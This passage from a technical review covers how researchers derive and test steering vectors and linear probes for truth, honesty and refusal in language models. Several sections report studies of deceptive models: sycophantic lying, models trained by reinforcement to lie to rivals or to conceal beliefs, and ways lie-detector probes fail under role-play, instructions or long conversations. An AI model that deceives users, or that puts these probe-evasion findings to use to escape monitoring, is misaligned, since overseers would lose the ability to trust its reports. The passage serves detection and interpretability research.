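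In a multiple-choice format, the contrasting examples can differ by a single token. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) show the model a question with two options and append either "A" or "B" as the answer. One example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the target behaviour is choosing the immediate reward. If the immediate reward were always option B, the direction would partly represent the letter B. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states always separated by letter, so they also checked whether they separated by behaviour. Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the options. When each letter marks the target behaviour equally often, the differences between the letters cancel in the average.

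Zou and colleagues tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and follow both instructions with the same true statement. The two prompts match closely in topic and length, but the hidden states may reflect the assigned role as well as honesty. Looser wording adds more differences between the prompts. One truthfulness pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for "an accurate factual summary of this event" in one prompt and for made-up, plausible-sounding details in the other, so the prompts differ in task as well as truthfulness.

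Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction using harmful and harmless requests, which are harder to match because the whole request changes. The two sets can easily differ in topic. If the harmful requests mostly concern weapons and the harmless ones mostly concern cooking, the direction will partly represent weapons. A safety-trained model also refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal vary together in the data even though, as noted earlier, models seem to represent them separately.

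Contrasting a model's successes with its failures can introduce another confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a task in which the model must label one sentence as following from or contradicting another. If nearly all the failures have the same correct label, subtracting failures from successes mostly yields a direction for the label. Drawing equal numbers of successes and failures from each label should cancel the label's effect.

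In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested how a topic confound affects a steering vector. For ten concepts, they compared a dataset with a natural mix of topics to one of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. They computed each vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that topic caused most of the drop. This correction requires topic labels. Their own method doesn't, and it scored 0.543 by keeping only directions along which the target examples vary more than the other examples do.

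### Which token and layer to read

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, and only some of these states encode the concept. To find out which, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt whose final task was to judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They ran the model again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied hidden states from the second run into the first, one at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer toward "TRUE".

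Hidden states had a large effect in three places: the city name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark took their truth representations from the full stop at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the hidden states sometimes clustered by that word. For example, all the statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false.

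The layer determines how abstract the direction is. In the early layers of the same model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite one. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then aligned. A vector from an early layer might therefore represent a close association between a city and a country, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues saw refusal examples separate by behaviour quite suddenly at layer 10. Steering had its largest effect around layer 13 in that model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Many researchers compute a vector at every layer and choose among them afterwards.

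Zou and colleagues usually read the last token of a template that asks about the concept, such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", but they also tried the tokens of the word "truthfulness". They compared these positions on TruthfulQA prompts with and without a misleading hint about the answer. In LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, the hint lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% at the middle token of "truthfulness". In the 70B model, the hint lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 58.1% at the last token and from 60.4% to 56.6% at the middle token, so the last token was still more accurate. The best token to read may therefore depend on the model.

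### Difference of means

With $n_+$ examples that have the property and $n_-$ that lack it, the difference of means is

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}.$$

Suppose two true statements have hidden states (3, 2) and (5, 0), and two false ones have (0, −2) and (2, −4). The mean is (4, 1) for the true statements and (1, −3) for the false ones. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (3, 4), the truthfulness arrow from the earlier example, and its unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto this direction are 3.4 and 3.0 for the true statements and −1.6 and −2.0 for the false ones, so it separates the two groups.

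If both sides have the same number of examples, the average difference is the same however one pairs them. In the example, subtracting (2, −4) from (3, 2) gives (1, 6), and subtracting (0, −2) from (5, 0) gives (5, 2), so the average is still (3, 4). Matched pairs are still useful because they balance the content of the two sets.

The method relies on everything except the concept averaging out. Random variation shrinks as the number of examples grows, but a systematic confound stays the same size. The method also applies the same shift to every input. Adding (3, 4) moves the average false state exactly onto the average true one, but it moves a state already at (4, 1) to (7, 5), beyond either of the true examples. Wehner and colleagues cite an analysis by Im and Li, which found that difference of means is optimal for matching negative examples to positive ones but causes large drops in performance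 on examples that were already positive.

### Probe weights

A researcher can instead train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction. Logistic regression, the usual choice, estimates the probability that a statement is true as

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels. It therefore optimises the separation of the two classes, which is a different goal from finding how the model stores truth.

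Marks and Tegmark explain how the direction found by a logistic regression probe can differ from the one along which the model stores truth, and the four states above illustrate this. Within each class, the states differ only by (2, −2), which might reflect the topic. If the classes are fully separable and nothing penalises large weights, logistic regression converges on the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that is (0.71, 0.71), which is at right angles to (2, −2). The gap between the nearest true and false states is 4.95 along this direction and 4.6 along (0.6, 0.8). The probe is a slightly better classifier, but if the model stores truth along (0.6, 0.8), the probe's direction is off by about 8 degrees. The error could be much larger in a real hidden state, where many features overlap.

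Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix makes a similar correction. Marks and Tegmark use this version to classify new statements from the same distribution, where the correction helps. In their experiments, the plain difference of means was about as accurate as other probes and had a stronger causal effect on the model's output.

Zou and colleagues found the same gap between classification and steering in LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, using pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression classified the scenarios most accurately, but adding or subtracting its weights barely changed the model's output. Difference of means did best overall in tests of classification, steering and removal.

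### Principal components and contrast-consistent search

Two other methods can find a direction without labelled examples. Zou and colleagues call theirs linear artificial tomography, or LAT. It pairs up the texts, subtracts one hidden state in each pair from the other, and scales every difference $d_i$ to length 1. The direction is the first principal component of these differences, which is the unit vector along which they vary most:

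$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big((d_i - \bar d) \cdot u\big)^2,$$

where $\bar d$ is their average.

In the example, subtracting (0, −2) from (3, 2) and (2, −4) from (5, 0) gives (3, 4) both times, which scales to (0.6, 0.8). Because the two differences are identical, subtracting their average would leave only zeros to analyse. For honest and dishonest instructions, Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference. The scaled differences, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), then vary along the right line, and a few labels are enough to identify which end is "true".

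LAT assumes that the concept is the largest source of variation between the members of a pair. If an unlabelled procedure happened to pair the two true statements together and the two false ones together, the differences would contain only topic, and the method could return (0.71, −0.71). Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough in practice, but that pairs that differ more in the concept give more consistent results. The method also does not correct for bad data. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* found that a vector computed from principal components failed in the same way as the difference of means, and cut accuracy on entailment examples to 44.2%.

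Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, uses logic in place of labels. Its data are pairs of statements with opposite truth values, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and it looks for a linear probe whose probabilities satisfy

$$P(x^+) = 1 - P(x^-).$$

A probe that always answered 50% would meet this condition, so the method also requires the two statements to lie far apart along the direction. The main weakness is that truth may not be the only feature that reverses within each pair. If one statement always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", a probe for the final word satisfies the condition perfectly. Marks and Tegmark note that these probes have had trouble generalising, especially in models that generate text one token at a time. Zou and colleagues compared LAT with contrast-consistent search on DeBERTa, an older model that reads text without generating it. Across six datasets,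 LAT averaged 82% and contrast-consistent search 69%.

Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of computing a direction, including the Inference-Time Intervention paper. Difference of means performed best in six, and probe weights generally came second. That makes difference of means a sensible default, though Wehner and colleagues warn that the field has few unbiased comparisons.

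### How many examples and which prompts

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how many pairs the difference of means needs to become stable. For each of 36 behaviours, it compared vectors computed from small random subsets with one computed from 500 pairs, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Ten pairs were often enough when an instruction described the behaviour and the vector came from the token just before the answer. But a vector can also stabilise quickly on a confound, so stability is necessary but doesn't show that the direction is the right one.

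The same work compared seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. For a single behaviour, the cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The directions still steered about equally well on average and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less and were sometimes opposite. One dataset therefore does not justify speaking of *the* direction for a behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues more generally that such directions are not unique.

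### Before or after the behaviour appears

The most systematic study of where to read hidden states is *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026). Ye and colleagues varied the text from which they read hidden states and kept the rest of the procedure the same. To get a direction for an emoji-heavy style, for example, one can use a prompt that requests emojis, an answer full of them, or both together. They tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 targets: mentioning one of 11 things such as coffee, adopting one of seven styles, refusing, and writing readable nonsense. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

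| Source of the hidden states | Success rate, last token | Success rate, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The hidden states that worked best came from text with no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful states occur when the model is about to produce the behaviour, and that later states mostly reflect that it has already happened. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, that are complete once the answer appears. States from just before the answer steered the model far better than an average over text that included the answer. When they removed the "about to" direction from vectors based on prompts and answers together, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

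These states also contain information unrelated to the target, such as the final question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues run the model on the same final question and unfinished answer, without the instruction and examples that set up the behaviour, and subtract the resulting hidden state. Replacing ordinary negative examples with this "tail subtraction" raised Gemma 2 9B's success rate from 0.601 to 0.863 with difference of means and from 0.769 to 0.862 with principal components. The gap between the two formulas also narrowed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of formula seems to matter less when the examples are well matched.

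The success rates are probably higher than everyday use would give, because each is the best result over many combinations of layer and strength. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions, prompt-only states still worked better than answer-only ones. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found no clear advantage in reading states before the answer. The results may disagree because that paper measured shifts between two multiple-choice answers, whereas Ye and colleagues judged written text.

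None of the 20 targets was truthfulness, and the best place to read for it may be different. Signs that a model is about to lie could well be visible before it answers, but the truth of a particular statement depends on words the model has not yet written. Reading before the answer may therefore suit a direction for honesty, while a direction for truth may be better read at the end of a finished statement, as Marks and Tegmark did.

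## Checking that a direction tracks truth or harm beyond its examples

A direction will usually separate the examples that produced it. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels, even random ones. Holding back some examples for testing catches this problem but misses confounds, such as the association between a city and its country, because the held-back examples contain them too. Before steering with a direction, researchers therefore need to test it on material where the likely confounds are absent or reversed.

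Researchers often score such tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect direction scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the direction separates the two groups but ranks them backwards.

### Transfer to new kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark designed their templated true/false datasets for this kind of test, on topics as different as city locations, Spanish vocabulary and comparisons of numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy, which a shared topic cannot explain.

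The training data for that test included both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for the two kinds, so a direction based on "larger than" alone would tend to rank "smaller than" statements backwards. In the 70B model, a common direction separated true from false for both kinds. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". The same method can therefore find a direction that tracks something close to truth in a large model but only superficial features in a smaller one.

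To rule out probability as the explanation, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where true sentences are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. So the models represent something about truth beyond the text's plausibility.

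Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions change the model's judgements. They showed it two Spanish translations labelled true or false and a third without a label, and added the direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement. Let $D$ be the probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of answering "FALSE", averaged over statements. The score for making false statements look true is

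$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the −0.6 to 0.1, the score is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the model accepts steered false statements as confidently as genuine true ones. The results for LLaMA-2-13B were:

| Source of the direction | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
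|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression and difference of means classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict the gap between the columns. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate but the steering weaker, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

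In the last row, a direction for likely text scored 0.70 on the steering test, though it has no special connection with truth. This is probably because truth and probability are correlated in the Spanish data. Successful steering on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents truth. Like the classification test, the steering test needs data in which the confounds are reversed.

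### One truth direction or several

The dispute over whether models have a general truth direction began with negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two earlier probing methods, one of them contrast-consistent search, and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Probes trained on plain statements could not classify the same statements in negated form. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

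In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that keeps a general truth direction. They describe the hidden state at the end of a statement with two directions, a general one $t_G$ and a polarity-sensitive one $t_P$:

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The difference between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for plain statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements points along $t_G + t_P$, and its readout separates true from false negated statements by

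$$2(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\big(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\big).$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ have equal length, the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

*Truth is Universal* reports that its classifier, which learns both directions, distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It also detected lies that the model told in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. When a reader asked whether $t_G$ might be a combination of more basic features, the reply conceded that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible kind of text. If it is, the classifier may fail on a kind that nobody has tried.

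Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on other such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. A researcher who chose layer 7 for the probe's accuracy on plain statements would therefore have found a direction that ranks false negations above true ones. The formula predicts this reversal whenever $t_P$ dominates, and at layer 7 $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, against 10% for $t_G$. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation.

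They also found limits unrelated to negation. A truth direction for arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", emerged much later in the model than one for city locations. So did one for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes generalised much less well when a statement took several steps to check. Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the direction, sometimes improving it.

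Training can also change the direction. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on simple statements in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. On negated statements about geography, these probes separated true from false with the wrong sign, apparently because they tracked whether the city and country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe had the right sign in both models. A check on a base model is therefore weak evidence about its chat version.

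A harder problem is that a probe that handles negation may still track a property related to truth, such as being commonly believed, instead of truth itself. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from such properties, a difficulty Levinstein and Herrmann had raised. This matters for steering because TruthfulQA consists largely of questions on which the common belief is false. A direction for common belief could pass every test on cities and Spanish words and still push the model toward popular misconceptions.

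### The truthfulness spectrum

One response to these failures is to train on more varied data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggested that a universal boundary between true and false may exist. Probes they trained on a single dataset transferred poorly, while training on more than 40 datasets gave much better results.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides of the dispute can be right because a model has some truth directions that work across many domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so it can fail on other domains even when a general direction exists, or succeed on them when the model also has specialised ones.

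They built datasets for five types of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: 99 is less than 100.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: judgements of whether an action is wrong.

The first four had about 1,200 statements each and the last had 4,000. The false versions used several kinds of change, such as a wrong number or a substituted name, so that the word "not" would not mark them as false.

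Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its own answers, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 8.5% of questions. The honest examples used the same biographies and questions, but the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

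For "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompts contained an instruction for the model to pretend to be dishonest, followed by true and false statements. The true statements counted as lies because they broke the user's expectation.

The main experiments used logistic regression at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, with hidden states averaged over the model's reply. Every probe scored above 0.95 within its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five types of truth also did well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and probes from earlier research failed in the same way. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A score that far below chance suggests that the probe partly tracked factual truth, which was reversed in its training labels.

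Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. So a single direction can work for every tested domain, although training on one domain doesn't find it. This result provides little evidence about domains left out of the training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

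Joint training may find a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose that true and false statements differ along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another. A probe trained on either domain is useless in the other, but the direction (0.71, 0.71) separates true from false in both. It would pass every classification test in these domains even if the model used only the two separate directions.

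#### Predicting transfer from geometry

Two domains can have related truth directions even when their probes have a cosine similarity near zero. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the ordinary cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero. In their data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions carried most of the variance in the hidden states. The ordinary cosine gives the same weight to the many dimensions along which hidden states barely vary.

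They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes would rank most statements in much the same order. Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

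The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' readouts on the test data, which helps explain its success. It is of limited use as a shortcut, because calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain, and the labelled examples for that probe could be used to test transfer directly. Its main value is to show that a low ordinary cosine similarity between probes is poor evidence of separate truth directions.

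#### Post-training and sycophancy

The gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods was smaller in base models. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern only when the probes used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational, and a score of 0.74 is too low for a dependable probe.

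#### General directions detect, specific ones steer

To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, projected out its direction, and repeated this several times. They then searched for directions in each domain separately in what was left. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate in every domain. The domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain but close to guessing in the others.

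The steering experiment used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, Ying and colleagues subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's.

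Both effects are small, and they were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Even the helpful directions mostly reinforced correct answers and rarely overturned wrong ones. The test also suited the specific directions, since most came from factual data and the questions were factual. The sycophancy direction did more damage than the general one. Ying and colleagues propose that a general direction may be a combination of specific directions, and that only the specific directions affect the output. In the two-dimensional example, half the squared length of a push along (0.71, 0.71) lies along a direction that is irrelevant to the statement at hand. A probe that works on every kind of statement may therefore be useful for monitoring but steer the model poorly.

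### Instructions, context and role

A direction's meaning can also change when the surrounding text changes but the facts stay the same. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements as true or false, with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. Under the deceptive instruction, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on plain statements fell from 97% to 10%. Mistral 7B barely complied, and its accuracy stayed at 92%.

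In Llama and Gemma 2 9B, linear probes could predict the answer under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The hidden states were similar after the truthful and neutral instructions but shifted sharply after the deceptive one, in Llama at around layers 10 to 15. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains under the deceptive instruction and that later layers reverse the answer. Their probes cannot establish this, because each was trained under only one instruction. If every label is the opposite of the truth, a probe that predicts the instructed lie also predicts the truth when its sign is reversed.

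Added documents have a milder effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters write text supporting or refuting a claim, with and without a relevant passage. For each claim, they computed a vector by subtracting the hidden state before a false completion from the one before a true completion. They then measured the angle between the vectors computed with and without the passage. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. A steering vector computed without documents may therefore fit worst when a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned.

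The largest changes occurred during conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B by giving it yes-or-no questions with right and wrong answers. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. On new questions, the wrong answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the right ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. Both directions had apparently tracked the answer that the situation called for, which in the original data was also the true or ethical one.

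Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the direction had to work in both ordinary and opposite-day settings. They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The direction still ranked answers to general science questions correctly. On questions about chakras, the ranking reversed, and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readout shifted back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories presented openly as fiction changed the readout much less.

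Larger models were more susceptible to the reversal. It was somewhat weaker in Gemma 12B, and Gemma 4B showed little change, so a direction that looks stable in a small model may be less stable in a larger one. However, the study covers only a few conversations.

The effect of steering could also reverse. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues used a direction read just before the answer. In an empty context, steering with it pushed the model toward "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the same intervention pushed the model's answers about chakras toward "No". In the consciousness conversation, it kept roughly its original effect, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

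Role-play also undermines probes built to catch lies. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. If only the conspiracy theorist says false things, a probe can appear to detect lies when it is just recognising the character.

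Models trained to conceal a belief pose a similar difficulty. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can also mislead with statements that are not false, which a truth probe would not be expected to flag.

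### Truth that a probe can read but steering barely moves

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the correct answer, the expected answer and the model's output can be told apart. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time.

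A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The true bit and the expected answer are identical in conversations with allies, so the labels don't show which one the probe has learned. They are opposites in conversations with rivals, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other, and the first probe scored 0.994 for the expected answer.

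Jayabahu then steered along the direction from which the truth could be read perfectly. Small additions, up to 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state, made none of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a version of Gemma that had only been instructed to lie, about 20% of answers to rivals were truthful before steering. With steering at small strengths spanning an eightfold range, between 21.4% and 22.6% were truthful, with no trend as strength increased.

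The effect of larger additions depended on the model. In the reward-trained Gemma, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even when the addition was longer than the hidden state. A reward-trained Qwen 2.5 14B responded only when the addition was more than twice the length of the hidden state. It then answered truthfully on 57% of the trials where the bit was 1.

The direction from conversations with allies tracked truth less accurately but usually changed the model's answers more. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma, steering with this direction varied the share of truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1 from 16% to 93%, depending on the strength and sign. Steering with the accurate truth direction varied that share only from 37% to 52%.

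These results don't prove that the model makes no use of the truth. After Jayabahu projected out the truth direction, the model's behaviour stayed the same, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly, so the projection had not removed the information. The prompt also contained the bit explicitly, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to compute the bit from a comparison, the probe stayed at chance until after layer 16 and later reached 1.000. That makes copying less likely, though steering along the truth direction had almost no effect in that version either.

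### What to test before steering

The easiest check is to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) did this for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The score was 0.938 with the true labels and averaged 0.588 with shuffled ones, and 95% of the shuffled scores were below 0.664. The shuffled average was above 0.5 because picking the best of many layers favours lucky results. The direction clearly reflected a real pattern in the data, but shuffling can't show whether that pattern was truth or a confound.

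The next step is to use examples for which the rival explanations predict different results. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses each fact in four forms: true and false statements, each with and without negation. For honesty, the data should include true and false statements under both honest and dishonest instructions, with right and wrong answers from the same character. For harm, it should include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, so that harmfulness and refusal no longer coincide. Jayabahu points out that such data may be unavailable for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

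Researchers should then keep the direction fixed while they change the prompt. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Training a new probe for each prompt gave scores from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe gave scores from 0.875 to 1.000. The fixed probe's scores are the relevant ones for steering, because an operator normally applies the same vector to every request. The test prompts should include long conversations, role-play and documents that contradict the model, if users are likely to supply them.

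Finally, a steering test should count results separately for each correct answer. At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma, strong additions along either of Jayabahu's directions made the model report 1 on every trial. Its reports were therefore true only when the bit was 1, and a test using only those trials would have recorded perfect truthfulness.

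## Applying the change: adding, projecting out, and choosing place and strength

A direction that passes these tests can still steer the model badly. The result also depends on how the operator changes the hidden state, for which requests, at which layer and tokens, and how strongly.

### Adding, projecting out and setting a level

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hidden state $h$ is (2, 1), the truthful direction $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the readout $h \cdot d$ is 2. The rest of the hidden state is the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. Four operations change this hidden state as follows:

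| Operation | Formula | Result | Readout | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 |
| Addition, $\alpha = 3$ | $h + \alpha d$ | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 5.10 |
| Projecting out | $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Setting a level, $m = 3.2$ | $h - (h \cdot d)\,d + m\,d$ | (2.72, 1.96) | 3.2 | 3.35 |
| Rotation, $\gamma = 0.98$ | $\lVert h \rVert\,(\gamma d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,e)$ | (1.67, 1.49) | 2.19 | 2.24 |

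In the last row, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$, $e$ is the remainder scaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ is the target cosine between the hidden state and the direction.

Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, no matter how truthful that state already is. This suits an operator who wants to shift the model's tendencies while keeping the differences between prompts.

Projecting out needs no strength setting, but it can only remove a concept, not add one. It also treats a readout of zero as the absence of the concept. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that zero does not mean absence, because typical hidden states can lie far from the origin. In the four-statement example, the readout averaged 3.2 for true statements and −1.8 for false ones, so zero lies 36% of the way from the false average to the true one. If $d$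 stood for toxicity instead, projecting it out would lower the readout of a toxic state from 3.2 to 0, but would also raise that of a polite state from −1.8 to 0.

Their alternative, affine concept editing, removes the existing component and puts a known amount in its place. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ as the average hidden states of the examples with and without the property, the formula is

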